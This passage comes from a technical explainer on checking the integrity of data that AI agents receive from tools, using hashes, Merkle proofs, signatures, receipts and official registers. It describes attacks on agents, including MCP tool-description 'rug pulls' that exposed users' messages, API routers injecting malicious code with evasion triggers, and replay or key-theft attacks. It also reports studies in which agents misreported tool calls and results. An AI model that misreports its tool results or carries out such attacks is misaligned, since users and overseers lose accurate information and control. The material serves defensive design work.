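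Very long numbers can cause the opposite problem, where different data produce the same digest. The canonical form stores numbers to about 16 digits, so two 18-digit filing reference numbers that differ only in the last digit could be rounded to the same value. The standard therefore requires such numbers to be written as text. Revenue of $540 million is not affected, because it has only 11 digits even in cents.

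### Answers with no digest to compare

The canonical form solves the problem of layout, but the runtime still needs a reference digest to compare against, and for a live answer there usually isn't one. To publish the digest of today's closing share price in advance, someone would have to know the price. The same is true of search results, news and last week's revenue when the agent asks the vendor for it. If a trusted party has already computed the digest of the correct record, the runtime could usually get the record from that party instead.

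A digest that the server computes when it answers can detect only changes made between the server and the runtime. A server that ignored a misnamed filter, as some did in Dip and colleagues' tests, would compute the digest over the wrong count, and the digest would match. Even showing that an answer came from a particular server requires a secret key that the server has and intermediaries don't.

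A digest of a live answer has a more modest use in record keeping. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. If someone later disputes what the agent received, an investigator can hash the stored result and compare it with the logged hash. As long as the log is protected from anyone who might want to rewrite it, a match shows that the stored result is the one that arrived, though not that the result was true.

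Other guidance offers little help with tool results. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, a web page from the US policy research organisation, covers connections between a model, its retriever and its tools, but doesn't explain how to check a tool result against a digest. It lists data integrity among six principles, which it credits to a software consultancy, and names several commercial products. It mentions checksums and hashing only once, in a vendor's advice on verifying a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned.

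### Files, datasets and stored filings

Checksums work well for data that someone fixes once and others use later, such as a dataset release, a software package, a cached document or an archived filing. The most detailed official advice is in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations use checksums and cryptographic hashes to verify that data have not changed in storage or transmission. CISA announced the guide on May 22 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

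Most of the detail concerns training data, but the mechanism is the same for documents that an agent reads. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses for images hosted on other people's sites. When a site's domain registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and replace the images. NSA and its partners estimate that buying enough control to poison a dataset effectively would cost about $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some. They advise curators to include a hash of each item in the list, and users to check each download against its hash and discard any that don't match.

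This defence works because the buyer of an expired site controls the image but not the list. However, the user also loses harmless images, because an image's hash changes even if the site's owner only resizes it.

A hash check can't detect false data that were added before the reference hash was computed. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its content twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a snapshot and leave editors no time to undo it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the snapshot would still match on every download, because it would be computed with the false edits already in the data.

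The agencies acknowledge that pages gathered straight from the web have no original curated version that anyone could attach a hash to. They suggest relying on agreement between many sites instead.

A checksum is much more useful for a company's filing, because the text doesn't change once the regulator has accepted it. An agent's operator can download the filing from the register, store its digest separately and check the cached copy before each use. If a disk error or an intruder changes 540 to 450 in the cache, the check fails. However, an amended filing is a new document with its own digest. The old copy still matches the old digest, so the operator has to find out whether a newer version exists. And if the first download was already altered, the altered copy will pass the check.

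The check also covers only the document. If the vendor's tool returns revenue of $450 million while a verified filing is in the cache, the answer and the filing can each pass their own checks. The runtime would still have to find the revenue in the filing and compare the two numbers.

### Verifying one record without the rest

A register may hold millions of records, while an agent needs only one. If the whole register has a single digest, the runtime would have to download every record to check one. A separate reference digest for each record would work, but the runtime would need a trustworthy copy of a very long list of digests.

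A Merkle tree reduces the list to one digest. Suppose the register holds four records, *r*₁ to *r*₄, with the company's revenue for the last four quarters. The latest quarter, *r*₄, has the $540 million, and *r*₃ has a genuine $450 million from the quarter before. Writing *H* for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the register computes:

```
h1 = H(r1)    h2 = H(r2)    h3 = H(r3)    h4 = H(r4)
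h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)            h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

The register publishes the root somewhere an attacker can't change it. When an agent asks for the latest quarter, the tool returns *r*₄ with two digests, *h*₃ and *h*₁₂. The runtime hashes *r*₄ to get *h*₄, then joins *h*₃ and *h*₄ and hashes the pair to get *h*₃₄. It does the same with *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ and compares the result with the published root, without receiving the other three records.

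If the tool changed 540 to 450, *h*₄ would change, and so would every digest computed from it. To make the false record pass, the tool would have to find substitutes for *h*₃ and *h*₁₂ that still led to the published root, which SHA-256 makes infeasible. Practical designs also mark records and pairs of digests differently before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.

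The proof stays short as the register grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one digest. For about a million records, the tool sends 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A valid proof shows that the record was in the register when the register computed the root, but not that it is the record the agent asked for. A tool could answer a question about the latest quarter with *r*₃ and a valid proof, so the runtime must also check the company and the quarter inside the record. Like an old filing, an old root can be out of date, and the original versions of records that the register has since amended will still verify against it.

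The tree does not contain calculated answers. If an agent asks which of the four quarters had the highest revenue, the tool can prove each of the four records, but the runtime has to compare them itself.

### Pinning a tool's definition

A live answer may have no reference digest, but most tools' descriptions rarely change, so developers can hash a tool's definition, meaning its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. According to its PyPI page, *mcpseal*, a small open-source program, starts each MCP server the developer uses, hashes every tool's definition and writes the digests to a lock file. Later connections run through a proxy that blocks any tool whose definition no longer matches. *MCP-Scan*, an analysis tool covered in *MCP-DPT*'s (2026) survey of MCP defences, also enforces pinning of trusted tools.

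Pinning is a response to the "rug pull", in which a provider maliciously changes a tool after the user has approved it. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, clients typically don't fetch and verify the whole definition again on later calls. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP itself has no way to pin the version of a tool's description, so a server may behave quite differently after an audit.

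NSA describes a test in which researchers demonstrated such a switch with the messaging service WhatsApp. A malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's messages. A pinned hash would have stopped matching when the description changed. It would also stop matching if an honest provider corrected a spelling mistake, so someone has to review each change and approve the new version.

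Pinning a tool's definition can miss silent alteration, because the provider can change the server's code without changing the definition. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several kinds of rug pull, including one in which the provider adds a backdoor to the code but keeps the interface the same. A revenue tool could then return $540 million on Monday and $450 million on Tuesday, and the definition's hash would match on both days because the tool's name, description and inputs had not changed. Pinning also doesn't help against a tool that was malicious from the start. If a developer had pinned Li and colleagues' FinancialsDataValidator, the lock file would have preserved its misleading description.

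When a tool runs on the developer's own machine, the developer can pin a hash of its code and libraries, which would expose a backdoor added later. With a remote server, the developer sees only the responses. Even unchanged code gives a false answer if the vendor's database now holds a wrong figure, and the only way to find that out is to check what the tool returns, for instance by sending it queries with known answers.

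## Can a signature show where the data came from?

A gateway that alters the revenue figure can also replace an ordinary digest sent with it, but it can't compute a valid value that depends on a secret key it doesn't have. Message authentication codes and digital signatures both use such a key, but differ in who can produce the value and who can check it.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a digest that depends on a key shared by the sender and the receiver. HMAC, the most common kind, hashes the key *K* together with the record *m*, then hashes the result with the key again:

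```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ c1) ‖ H( (K ⊕ c2) ‖ m ) )
```

*H* and ‖ have the same meaning as in the Merkle tree, c1 and c2 are fixed constants, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. If the digest were a single hash of the key followed by the record, someone who saw it could add text to the end of the record and compute a valid digest for the longer version without knowing the key. The outer hash prevents this.

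If the data vendor's server and the agent's runtime share the key *K*, a gateway without *K* can't produce a valid MAC for $450 million. But the runtime can, so the MAC can't prove what the vendor sent if the vendor and the agent's operator later disagree about it.

A digital signature can, because only the signer has the private key that makes it, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, works with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a fixed point *B* by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The signer has a secret number *a* and publishes the point *A* = *aB*. Signing a record *m* and checking the signature then work like this:

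```
Signer:    choose a secret r
           R = rB
           k = hash(R ‖ A ‖ m)
           s = r + k·a
           send m with the signature (R, s)

Verifier:  compute k from R, A and m
           accept if sB = R + kA
```

The two sides are equal because *sB* = *rB* + *k*·*aB*. If a gateway changes the revenue in *m*, the verifier computes a different *k* and the equation fails. The gateway would then need a new *s*, which it can't compute without the secret *a*.

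The runtime also needs the right public key. An attacker who can replace it with their own public key can sign a false record that the runtime will accept. Developers can store the right key in advance or rely on a certificate, in which a trusted authority states whose key it is.

### Who signs

A signature by the filing's publisher (the company or the regulator) gives the widest protection. It stays with the filing through the vendor's database and every gateway, so the runtime can detect a change made anywhere on the way. But a financial-data tool usually extracts the revenue and returns it in its own format, which the signature doesn't cover. For the runtime to check the revenue, the tool would also have to return the signed filing, and the runtime would have to find the revenue in it.

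A tool server can sign its responses more easily. Its signature reveals whether a gateway changed the response. But if the vendor copied the figure from the wrong column, the server will still sign $450 million, and the signature will be valid.

The runtime can sign a receipt that records the call, its inputs and the digest of the result. If a tool returns a figure of $450 million, the receipt proves only that the runtime received that figure. The receipt can be used later to detect edits to the log or a different number in the model's answer.

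The table shows which signatures would still be valid after the figure changes from 540 to 450, assuming each signature stays with the record it covers.

| Where the figure changes | Publisher's signature | Tool server's signature | Runtime's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the company's books, before filing | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| In the vendor's database | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| At a gateway before the runtime | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
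| In the runtime's log, afterwards | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The company that provides the language model could also sign the model's responses. That would show which answer or tool call the model produced, but not whether the revenue in its input was correct.

### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

Connections to https addresses use TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts the traffic, detects changes to it and checks a certificate that identifies the server. The revenue figure usually crosses several such connections, for example from the register to the vendor, from the vendor to a gateway and from the gateway to the runtime.

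Each connection protects the figure only between its own two ends. The gateway decrypts the figure of $540 million and could change it to $450 million before encrypting it again for the runtime. The runtime's certificate check would still succeed, because the runtime really is connected to the gateway.

TLS also leaves no evidence that a third party could check later. The client and the server share the keys that protect the session, so the client could write a false transcript and compute valid authentication values for it.

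### Routers between the agent and the model

The same weakness exists between the runtime and the model. Many developers reach models through an API router, a service that accepts requests at one address and forwards them to several model providers. The router decrypts everything that passes through it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often such routers misbehave. They bought access to 28 paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 routers (2.1 percent), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials that the team had planted as bait.

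These percentages don't describe routers that large companies run for themselves, because the sample came from online marketplaces and public lists. They may also be too low for the routers in the sample. Two routers used triggers to evade detection, so a router that passes a test can still misbehave later.

Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. They also tested defences that a client can run alone. One of these, a screen for unusual responses, flagged 89 percent of plain injections but only about half of the evasive ones, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study. According to the post, the researchers favour a response envelope signed by the provider. A client could then check that the router between it and the provider had not changed the model's tool call.

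The study counted altered model responses, not altered tool results. But a router handles tool results too, because the runtime sends them to the model in its next request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal for securing routers, lists tool outputs among the data that a router sees unencrypted. A router could therefore change the revenue just before the model reads it. A provider's signature would reveal this only if it covered the request as well as the response.

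### Signing requests and responses

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024 (RFC 9421), gives servers a general way to sign web traffic. It works together with Content-Digest, the field from Polli and Pardue's standard that carries a digest of the message body:

1. The server computes the digest of the response body and puts it in Content-Digest.
2. It chooses which parts of the message to cover, such as the status code and Content-Digest. It can include parts of the request, which ties the answer to the question.
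3. It writes these parts in a fixed layout, adds details such as the time and the name of the key, and signs the resulting text.
4. The receiver rebuilds the text from the message that arrived and checks the signature. It then hashes the body and compares the result with Content-Digest.

The signature covers the digest, not the body, so a runtime that doesn't check the body against the digest would accept a false revenue figure under a valid signature. If the server leaves Content-Digest out of the signed parts, the signature doesn't protect the body.

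The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for purchases by agents. Its *Message Signatures* specification defines signatures for requests and responses, with a SHA-256 digest of the body. The digest covers exact bytes, so the signature fails if a harmless gateway reorders the JSON keys.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature format for model APIs that tolerates such changes. The provider adds a signed attestation to its normal response. The attestation contains a request commitment and an output commitment, which are SHA-256 digests of the request and the response in canonical form. The runtime computes its own digests of what it sent and received. If a router changed the tool result in the request from 540 to 450, the provider's request commitment would not match the runtime's.

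Some intermediaries have good reasons to change a request, for example to add a tracking number, so AEX lets the client choose whether to cover the whole request, everything except certain top-level fields, or only certain fields. A client that names only certain fields also commits to which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't add one without being detected. If the client leaves out the list of messages, every tool result in it is unprotected.

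A trusted gateway that rewrites the prompt can sign its own receipt linking the request commitments from before and after the change. The client can also mark the attestation as required. A service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

Models often send their responses in small chunks, and a separate signature on each chunk would not reveal a missing one. AEX links the chunks in a chain. Leaving out the fixed labels that it adds before hashing, the computation is:

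```
chain_0 = H(r ‖ e)
chain_i = H(chain_(i-1) ‖ H(i ‖ C_i))
```

Here *r* is the request commitment, *e* is the commitment to the request as the provider finally executed it, and *C_i* is the *i*th chunk. If anyone changes, removes, adds or reorders a chunk, the final value changes. The provider can also sign an intermediate value, so a client whose connection breaks knows which part of the answer it can trust.

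Guan claims only that AEX shows a relation between one request and one output. AEX doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the provider used a particular model, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. Guan tested a prototype with a simulated provider, proxy and gateway. Tool servers also exchange JSON and could use the same construction, but the published profile is for model APIs.

### Receipts made by the runtime

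Signatures from publishers, tool servers or model providers require someone else to change their software. A runtime can make receipts on its own, which helps explain why several receipt designs appeared in 2026.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a system called NABAOS. Its runtime executes each tool call, writes a receipt and protects it with an HMAC, using a key that the model never sees. The model receives the tool result and the receipt's number. It then labels each claim in its answer, for example as a direct report or an inference, and cites the supporting receipt. Software compares the claims with the receipts.

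| Field | Contents | In the printed HMAC input? |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique number for the receipt | Yes |
| tool_name | The tool that ran | Yes |
| input_hash | SHA-256 of the inputs in canonical form | Yes |
| output_hash | SHA-256 of the raw result | Yes |
| result_count | How many items the tool returned | No |
| facts | Values taken from the result, such as names or prices | No |
| timestamp_ms | Time of the call | Yes |
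| duration_ms | How long the call took | No |

According to the paper's text, changing the result count invalidates the signature, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts. If the software follows the formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change the recorded revenue without invalidating the HMAC. The omission matters because the checking software compares the model's claims with these two fields. An auditor who still had the raw result could hash it, compare the hash with output_hash and extract the facts again. Adding the missing fields to the HMAC input would be a simpler fix.

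Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 written scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error by the model. It caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing. It also caught 89.1 percent of facts that differed from the tool result and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. Inferences presented as facts (82.3 percent) and invented sources (78.4 percent) were harder to catch. Checking added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

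Basu reports an overall rate of 91 percent, but each of the six kinds of error appears 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, 87.2 percent. The system also raised false alarms in 4 percent of the clean scenarios. Basu notes that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

More importantly for silent alteration, all the planted errors were in the model's answers, not the tool results. If the tool returns $450 million when the true figure is $540 million, and the model repeats $450 million, the claim matches the receipt. The software would flag a mismatch if the model gave the true figure.

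A receipt is also trustworthy only if its signing key stays secret. If the runtime keeps the key in the same process as the agent, a malicious plug-in there could read it and forge receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing to a separate proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy signs with Ed25519 and removes the key from the settings that each server inherits when it starts. If the key is in a file on the same machine, the proxy also has to run under its own user account or in a container, because other programs under the same account could read the file.

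The proxy records whether a call ran and whether it succeeded, so a model can't cite a rejected call as evidence of a completed action. It adds each receipt to a Merkle tree, which makes later edits to the log detectable. In Maxwell's tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and accepted all 200 originals. When it compared receipts with the model's prose in 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate replies.

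A genuine receipt can be attached to the wrong claim. For example, an agent might cite a valid receipt for last year's revenue to support a statement about this year's. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by computing one digest over the exact claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the sequence of steps that produced the answer. They made 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to another claim or another run, and their checks detected 1,275. When they used citations and a separate log instead, the checks detected only 18 percent of receipts moved to another claim.

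Creating and checking these records took about 2 milliseconds per run. However, the joint digest uses no secret key, so someone who could rewrite the whole record could also compute a new digest. Hu and colleagues assume the recorder is honest. They check separately whether a record is intact and whether the source supports the claim. In one test, their checks rejected all 144 records with structural damage. Their simple word-matching test for support accepted all 16 claims written to fool it.

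### Proving what a website sent

If the regulator doesn't sign its filings, a vendor may still be able to prove what the regulator's website sent. TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol published in 2020, turn an ordinary TLS session into evidence for someone else. A TLS client could normally forge its own transcript, so both systems prevent this by giving the client only part of the session's secret keys.

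For the revenue figure, the vendor would be the prover and the agent's runtime could be the verifier. Together they act as the client in a connection to the regulator's site, and each holds a share of the keys. The site handles this as a normal connection and needs no new software. When the encrypted page arrives, the vendor has to commit to it before learning enough to forge a different one. The vendor can then reveal the revenue and hide the rest, including any password it used to log in. DECO can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

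If the page lists $540 million, the vendor can't produce a valid proof that it lists $450 million. The verifier has to trust the regulator's certificate and the cryptography, but not the vendor. When the runtime can't take part in the session, a separate notary can take its place and sign the result. The runtime then has to trust the notary as well, because the notary and the vendor could forge a transcript by combining their key shares.

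The joint computation takes more time and bandwidth than a signature. It can add seconds to a request, and early versions of TLSNotary needed tens of megabytes of traffic to prove an exchange of a few kilobytes. That may be acceptable for a quarterly filing, but not for a price feed that updates every second. A runtime that can open the regulator's site itself doesn't need the proof, because its own TLS connection shows where the page came from.

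### Are receipts enough?

Basu argues that receipts are a better choice for personal assistants than zero-knowledge proofs that a model ran correctly. One such proof system takes minutes per query, and its users would learn only that the computation was correct, even though a model that runs correctly can still give a false answer. Basu thinks users worry less about whether a provider swapped the model than about whether the assistant's claims match what its tools returned.

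That is a good argument against proving the model's computation, but it doesn't show that receipts can replace evidence of where the data came from. A proof of a web session concerns what the regulator's site sent, and a receipt from the runtime can't establish that. Basu himself presents the two kinds of proof as answers to different questions and suggests that developers could combine them.

Researchers who work on routers assume instead that the operator in the middle may be dishonest, so a receipt from that operator has little value. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes to run the router inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Before sending any data, the client checks a measurement that identifies the code in the enclave. The design needs no help from model providers, but the client has to trust the hardware and the router's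 code. *VeriRouter* (2026), another design for checking routers, assumes that the providers don't collude with the router, and it doesn't try to verify that responses are accurate.

How useful signed receipts are depends on who needs to trust them. A developer who controls the runtime and wants to catch a model's misreporting can rely on receipts, which add almost no overhead. An outside auditor who distrusts the developer gains less from them, because the developer has the key and could sign a false record. If the incorrect $450 million figure is already in the vendor's database, a receipt preserves evidence for a later investigation but doesn't warn anyone at the time.

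### What is in use now

Some model providers already return fields with "signature" in their name, but these don't authenticate tool results. According to the companies' 2025 documentation, Anthropic attached a signature to blocks of a model's reasoning, and Google's Gemini API returned "thought signatures". Developers pass these values back in the next request so that the provider can verify or restore the earlier reasoning. Developers have no public key to check the values themselves.

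MCP doesn't provide signed results either. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, describes fields for a result's content, structured data and error status, but none for a signature or digest. The same revision recommends that servers identify themselves by name in the metadata of every result. The name is unsigned, and the documentation warns that two servers may use the same one.

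MCP's security work has focused on access. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the changes in each version since the launch in 2024, when MCP had no authorization framework. The later rules control which client may call a server and with what permissions, but they don't let the client verify the data it gets back.

The official Model Context Protocol index lists more than 40 final or accepted proposals. Judging by their titles, none of them adds signatures to tool results. The index doesn't show every idea under discussion, because a proposal stays a draft until a working group or the core maintainers sponsor it.

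Outside that process, *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed envelope around each MCP message. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and it expires in February 2027. Programs without MCPS could still communicate with those that have it, but without verification, so a runtime would have to refuse unsigned results to be protected.

*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft, requires a signature but makes the digest of associated data, such as a tool's input, optional. A receipt could therefore follow the format and still not cover the revenue figure.

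There is little practical experience with any of this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found that few reported protecting their records against tampering.

### Valid signatures on the wrong data

A gateway can carry out a replay attack by saving the vendor's signed response and sending it again after the company amends its filing, because the signature on the old response will still be valid.

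One defence is a nonce, a random number that the runtime includes in its request and the server includes in its signed response. An old response would contain the wrong nonce. AEX supports this, but Guan points out that the client still needs its own rule for rejecting old or repeated values. The signed text should also identify the question. Otherwise, a gateway could answer a request about one company with a fresh response about another.

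A nonce works only if the signer is online. A regulator that signed a filing last week can't have included a number that the runtime chose today. It could instead give each signature an expiry date or publish a signed, dated list of the latest versions. The July MCP revision includes a freshness hint for how long clients may keep a copy of a list or document, but the hint is unsigned, so an intermediary can change it.

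A stolen key is worse than a replay because the thief can sign any figure. With a MAC, the thief can take the key from either the sender or the receiver. UCP recommends that companies change their signing keys every 90 days. After a theft, they should remove the stolen key at once, and receivers should reject every signature made with it. That also invalidates genuine records from before the theft, unless a trusted log shows when they were signed.

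Protecting the key does not help if the signer signs false data. If the vendor's database wrongly lists a figure as $450 million, the vendor's server can sign it with a fresh nonce and a well-guarded key, and every check will succeed. Maxwell acknowledges that a faulty or malicious server produces "a validly signed false receipt". Basu warns that an attacker who controls a tool could have false data marked "Fully Verified", which might make users trust it more than they would without a label.

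## How is a returned value checked against an official source?

Comparing the vendor's $450 million with the $540 million in the company's filing can expose an error that a valid signature can't, and it needs no help from the vendor. The runtime has to get the figure from the body that issues it and make sure that both figures describe the same thing:

1. Write the tool result as a claim with separate fields for the entity, the quantity, the period, the unit and the value.
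2. Choose the official source for that kind of fact, such as the securities regulator for reported revenue.
3. Fetch the official value by a route that avoids the first tool's server. Otherwise, whoever altered the first answer could alter the second.
4. Convert both values to the same unit and period.
5. Compare them within a tolerance that allows for rounding.
6. If they differ by more than that, look for the cause and classify the mismatch.

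The runtime should take the entity, quantity and period from the user's question, not from the tool result. Li and colleagues' malicious tool replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's. If the runtime copied the ticker from the result, it would look up Nike in the register, the two values would agree, and the check would miss the substitution.

Ordinary code can do most of the checking against an official source, which is safer than leaving it to the model. In Tao and Yin's controlled experiment, the model never made a successful query of a different kind when the new result was also false.

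### Why the number alone is not enough

A number can appear in an official filing and still be the wrong answer. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked agents 540 questions about documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. The group held 2,854,645, but GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group.

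Zhu and colleagues judged each number separately on three checks. The value check compares its digits and arithmetic with the source. The binding check tests whether the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope in the claim (scope could be one firm or its whole group, for example). The support check tests whether the cited source is a primary filing that no later one has replaced, and whether it backs both the number and its meaning. Across three agents, 95 to 99 percent of the numbers passed the value check. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68 to 82 percent had the right digits but the wrong meaning. Questions about groups of affiliated investment managers were the hardest, with fewer than half of the numbers passing the binding check.

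The exact rates depend on the scoring software. Fixing its bugs raised one agent's binding score from 70.8 to 93.8 percent without any change to the agent's answers. The agents made the errors themselves, since nobody altered the filings. But a tool can mix up a firm and its group just as easily, and a runtime that only searches the filing for the number 256 would approve the result.

### Finding the quarter's revenue

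US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each number with an accounting concept, a period and a unit. The SEC's *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* describes a free public service that returns these numbers as JSON and needs no password or key. Its company-facts interface returns all the available data for one company in a single response. For the fictional Example Corp, the runtime has to match four things.

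The first step is to confirm that the runtime has the right company. The SEC identifies each filer by a ten-digit number, the central index key. For this check, the runtime can use a separate interface that lists each company's current name, former names and ticker symbols.

The next item to check is the reporting tag, which labels the accounting concept. Revenue can appear under several tags. In a sample response from tldrfiling, a blog about SEC data, Apple's revenue appears under "Revenue from Contract with Customer, Excluding Assessed Tax". Other companies use a broader tag, and some have changed tags over the years. A developer therefore needs a list of acceptable tags for each company, or at least a rule for choosing among them.

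The period causes the most trouble. A second-quarter report usually gives revenue for the three months and for the year to date, each next to the figure from a year earlier. Example Corp's report would produce four records:

| Start | End | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | $540 million |
| January 1, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | $990 million |
| April 1, 2025 | June 30, 2025 | $500 million |
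| January 1, 2025 | June 30, 2025 | $970 million |

All four numbers have the same fiscal-year and fiscal-period codes, 2026 and Q2, because these codes describe the report in which each number appeared. A program that selects by the codes alone could pick any of the four, but their start and end dates distinguish them.

Finally, the two values must be compared on the same scale. The sample record gives Apple's revenue for fiscal 2024 as 391035000000, in dollars. The income statement reproduced in *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) shows 391,035 under the heading "USD millions". A runtime that ignored the heading would conclude that these equal amounts differ by a factor of a million.

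Companies usually don't file a separate report for the fourth quarter, so the runtime has to subtract the figure for the first nine months from the full-year figure. The SEC's interface includes only numbers that use a standard tag and apply to the whole company, so it omits the revenue of a single division and anything under a tag the company invented. If the runtime finds no record, it should report that it couldn't check the value rather than treat the value as false.

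The runtime should also check that the record it receives is for the company and dates it requested, because public data services can ignore a badly written filter, as Dip and colleagues found.

### How large a difference to allow

The vendor and the company may round the same revenue differently, so an exact comparison would raise false alarms. Hall and colleagues allow a difference of up to half a unit in the last place that the filing reports. If the filing reports revenue in whole millions, the tolerance is $0.5 million, so for a reported $540 million, any value from $539.5 million to $540.5 million passes.

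If the tool also rounds its value, the tolerance has to cover both. Rounding to a unit *u* moves a number by at most *u*/2, so two rounded versions of the same revenue can differ by up to half the sum of their units:

```
|tool value - official value| <= (u_tool + u_official) / 2
```

When both values are given in whole millions, rounding can account for a difference of at most $1 million. $450 million and $540 million differ by $90 million, so rounding can't explain it.

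The check is weak when the tool rounds heavily. If the tool returns "$0.5 billion", the rounding unit is $100 million and the tolerance is just over $50 million. Revenue figures of $540 million and $450 million both pass, so the check can't distinguish the true figure from the false one. The runtime should request a more precise value.

Rounding also affects calculated values. If revenue rose from $500 million to $540 million, both rounded to the nearest million, the growth rate is between 7.8 and 8.2 percent. The altered figure gives a decline of 10 percent, which is far outside this range.

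A percentage tolerance is easier to program, but it can hide errors. A 1 percent tolerance on revenue of $540 million allows an error of up to $5.4 million.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

A difference larger than the tolerance doesn't prove tampering, because both figures may be genuine but describe different things. A field in one of the records usually shows why they differ.

| Cause | Example | Field that identifies it |
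|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The company amended its filing | Form type and filing date |
| Later revision | A statistics office updated its estimate | Date of the estimate, or vintage |
| Different definition | The vendor uses the company's own "adjusted" measure | Reporting tag and accounting basis |
| Different scope | The figure covers one division | Entity or segment |
| Different period | The figure is from the previous quarter | Start and end dates |
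| Different scale | One source reports thousands | Unit, and sometimes the filing date |
| Time zone | A trade at 9 p.m. in New York has the next day's date in UTC, the international reference time | Timestamp with its offset from UTC |
| Delay | The company has announced results but not yet filed them | Filing date and retrieval time |

The scale of a reported value can depend on the filing date because the rules of a form can change. Zhu and colleagues give the example of Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their holdings. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023, and in dollars after that. A tool that missed the change would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. An amendment to this form can either replace the earlier list or add to it, so a program that treats both types alike will drop holdings or count them twice.

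A label such as "restatement" is a guess until the runtime finds a record that produces the tool's value. If Example Corp first reported $450 million and later amended it to $540 million, the company-facts response should contain both numbers with different filing dates. If no earlier filing contains $450 million, a restatement can't be the cause of the mismatch.

In the example, $450 million is the company's actual revenue for the first quarter. The runtime would find it under the dates January 1 to March 31, so the vendor probably read the wrong column. An attack is still possible, because an attacker might choose an old figure to make it look like this kind of mistake. Either way, $450 million is the wrong answer to a question about the second quarter. The search should be limited to the same company, the same or a related tag, and nearby periods, because a large company reports thousands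 of numbers and one of them will often be close to $450 million by chance.

Updates to the register can also be delayed. SEC says new filings typically reach the XBRL interfaces in under a minute, though they can take longer at busy times, and that it rebuilds the bulk files once a night. According to SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data*, staff can also correct or remove a filing after accepting it, and the full and quarterly indexes include these changes only after a weekly rebuild. A runtime that uses a saved index may therefore compare a vendor's up-to-date figure with an old official one.

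### Figures that change after publication

Economic statistics often cause innocent mismatches because statistics offices publish early estimates and revise them as more data arrive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025. A month later it lowered the estimate to 14,000, and a month after that to a loss of 13,000. If a tool returns 147,000, the value may be an unaltered copy of the first estimate.

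Each published version of a statistic is called a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps old vintages in a public archive named ALFRED, which records the month each value describes and the period during which it was the latest available. To check the 147,000, the runtime looks up the June figure as it stood in mid-July 2025. If the two values match, the tool is out of date but not corrupted.

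The right vintage depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many jobs the economy gained or lost in June 2025 needs the latest estimate, but a test of whether a trading strategy would have worked that July needs the first one, because traders didn't have the later figures.

ALFRED stores employment as a total, so the runtime has to subtract May's total from June's to get the change. Both totals must come from the same vintage, or the result will also include the revision to May.

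### Registers for papers and software flaws

The same procedure applies outside finance, though the gaps differ. For scholarly papers, the runtime can query Crossref, a non-profit organisation through which publishers register permanent identifiers called DOIs. Given a DOI, Crossref returns the title, authors, journal and publication dates. Comparing these with the tool's output can show that the tool has attached a real DOI to the wrong paper.

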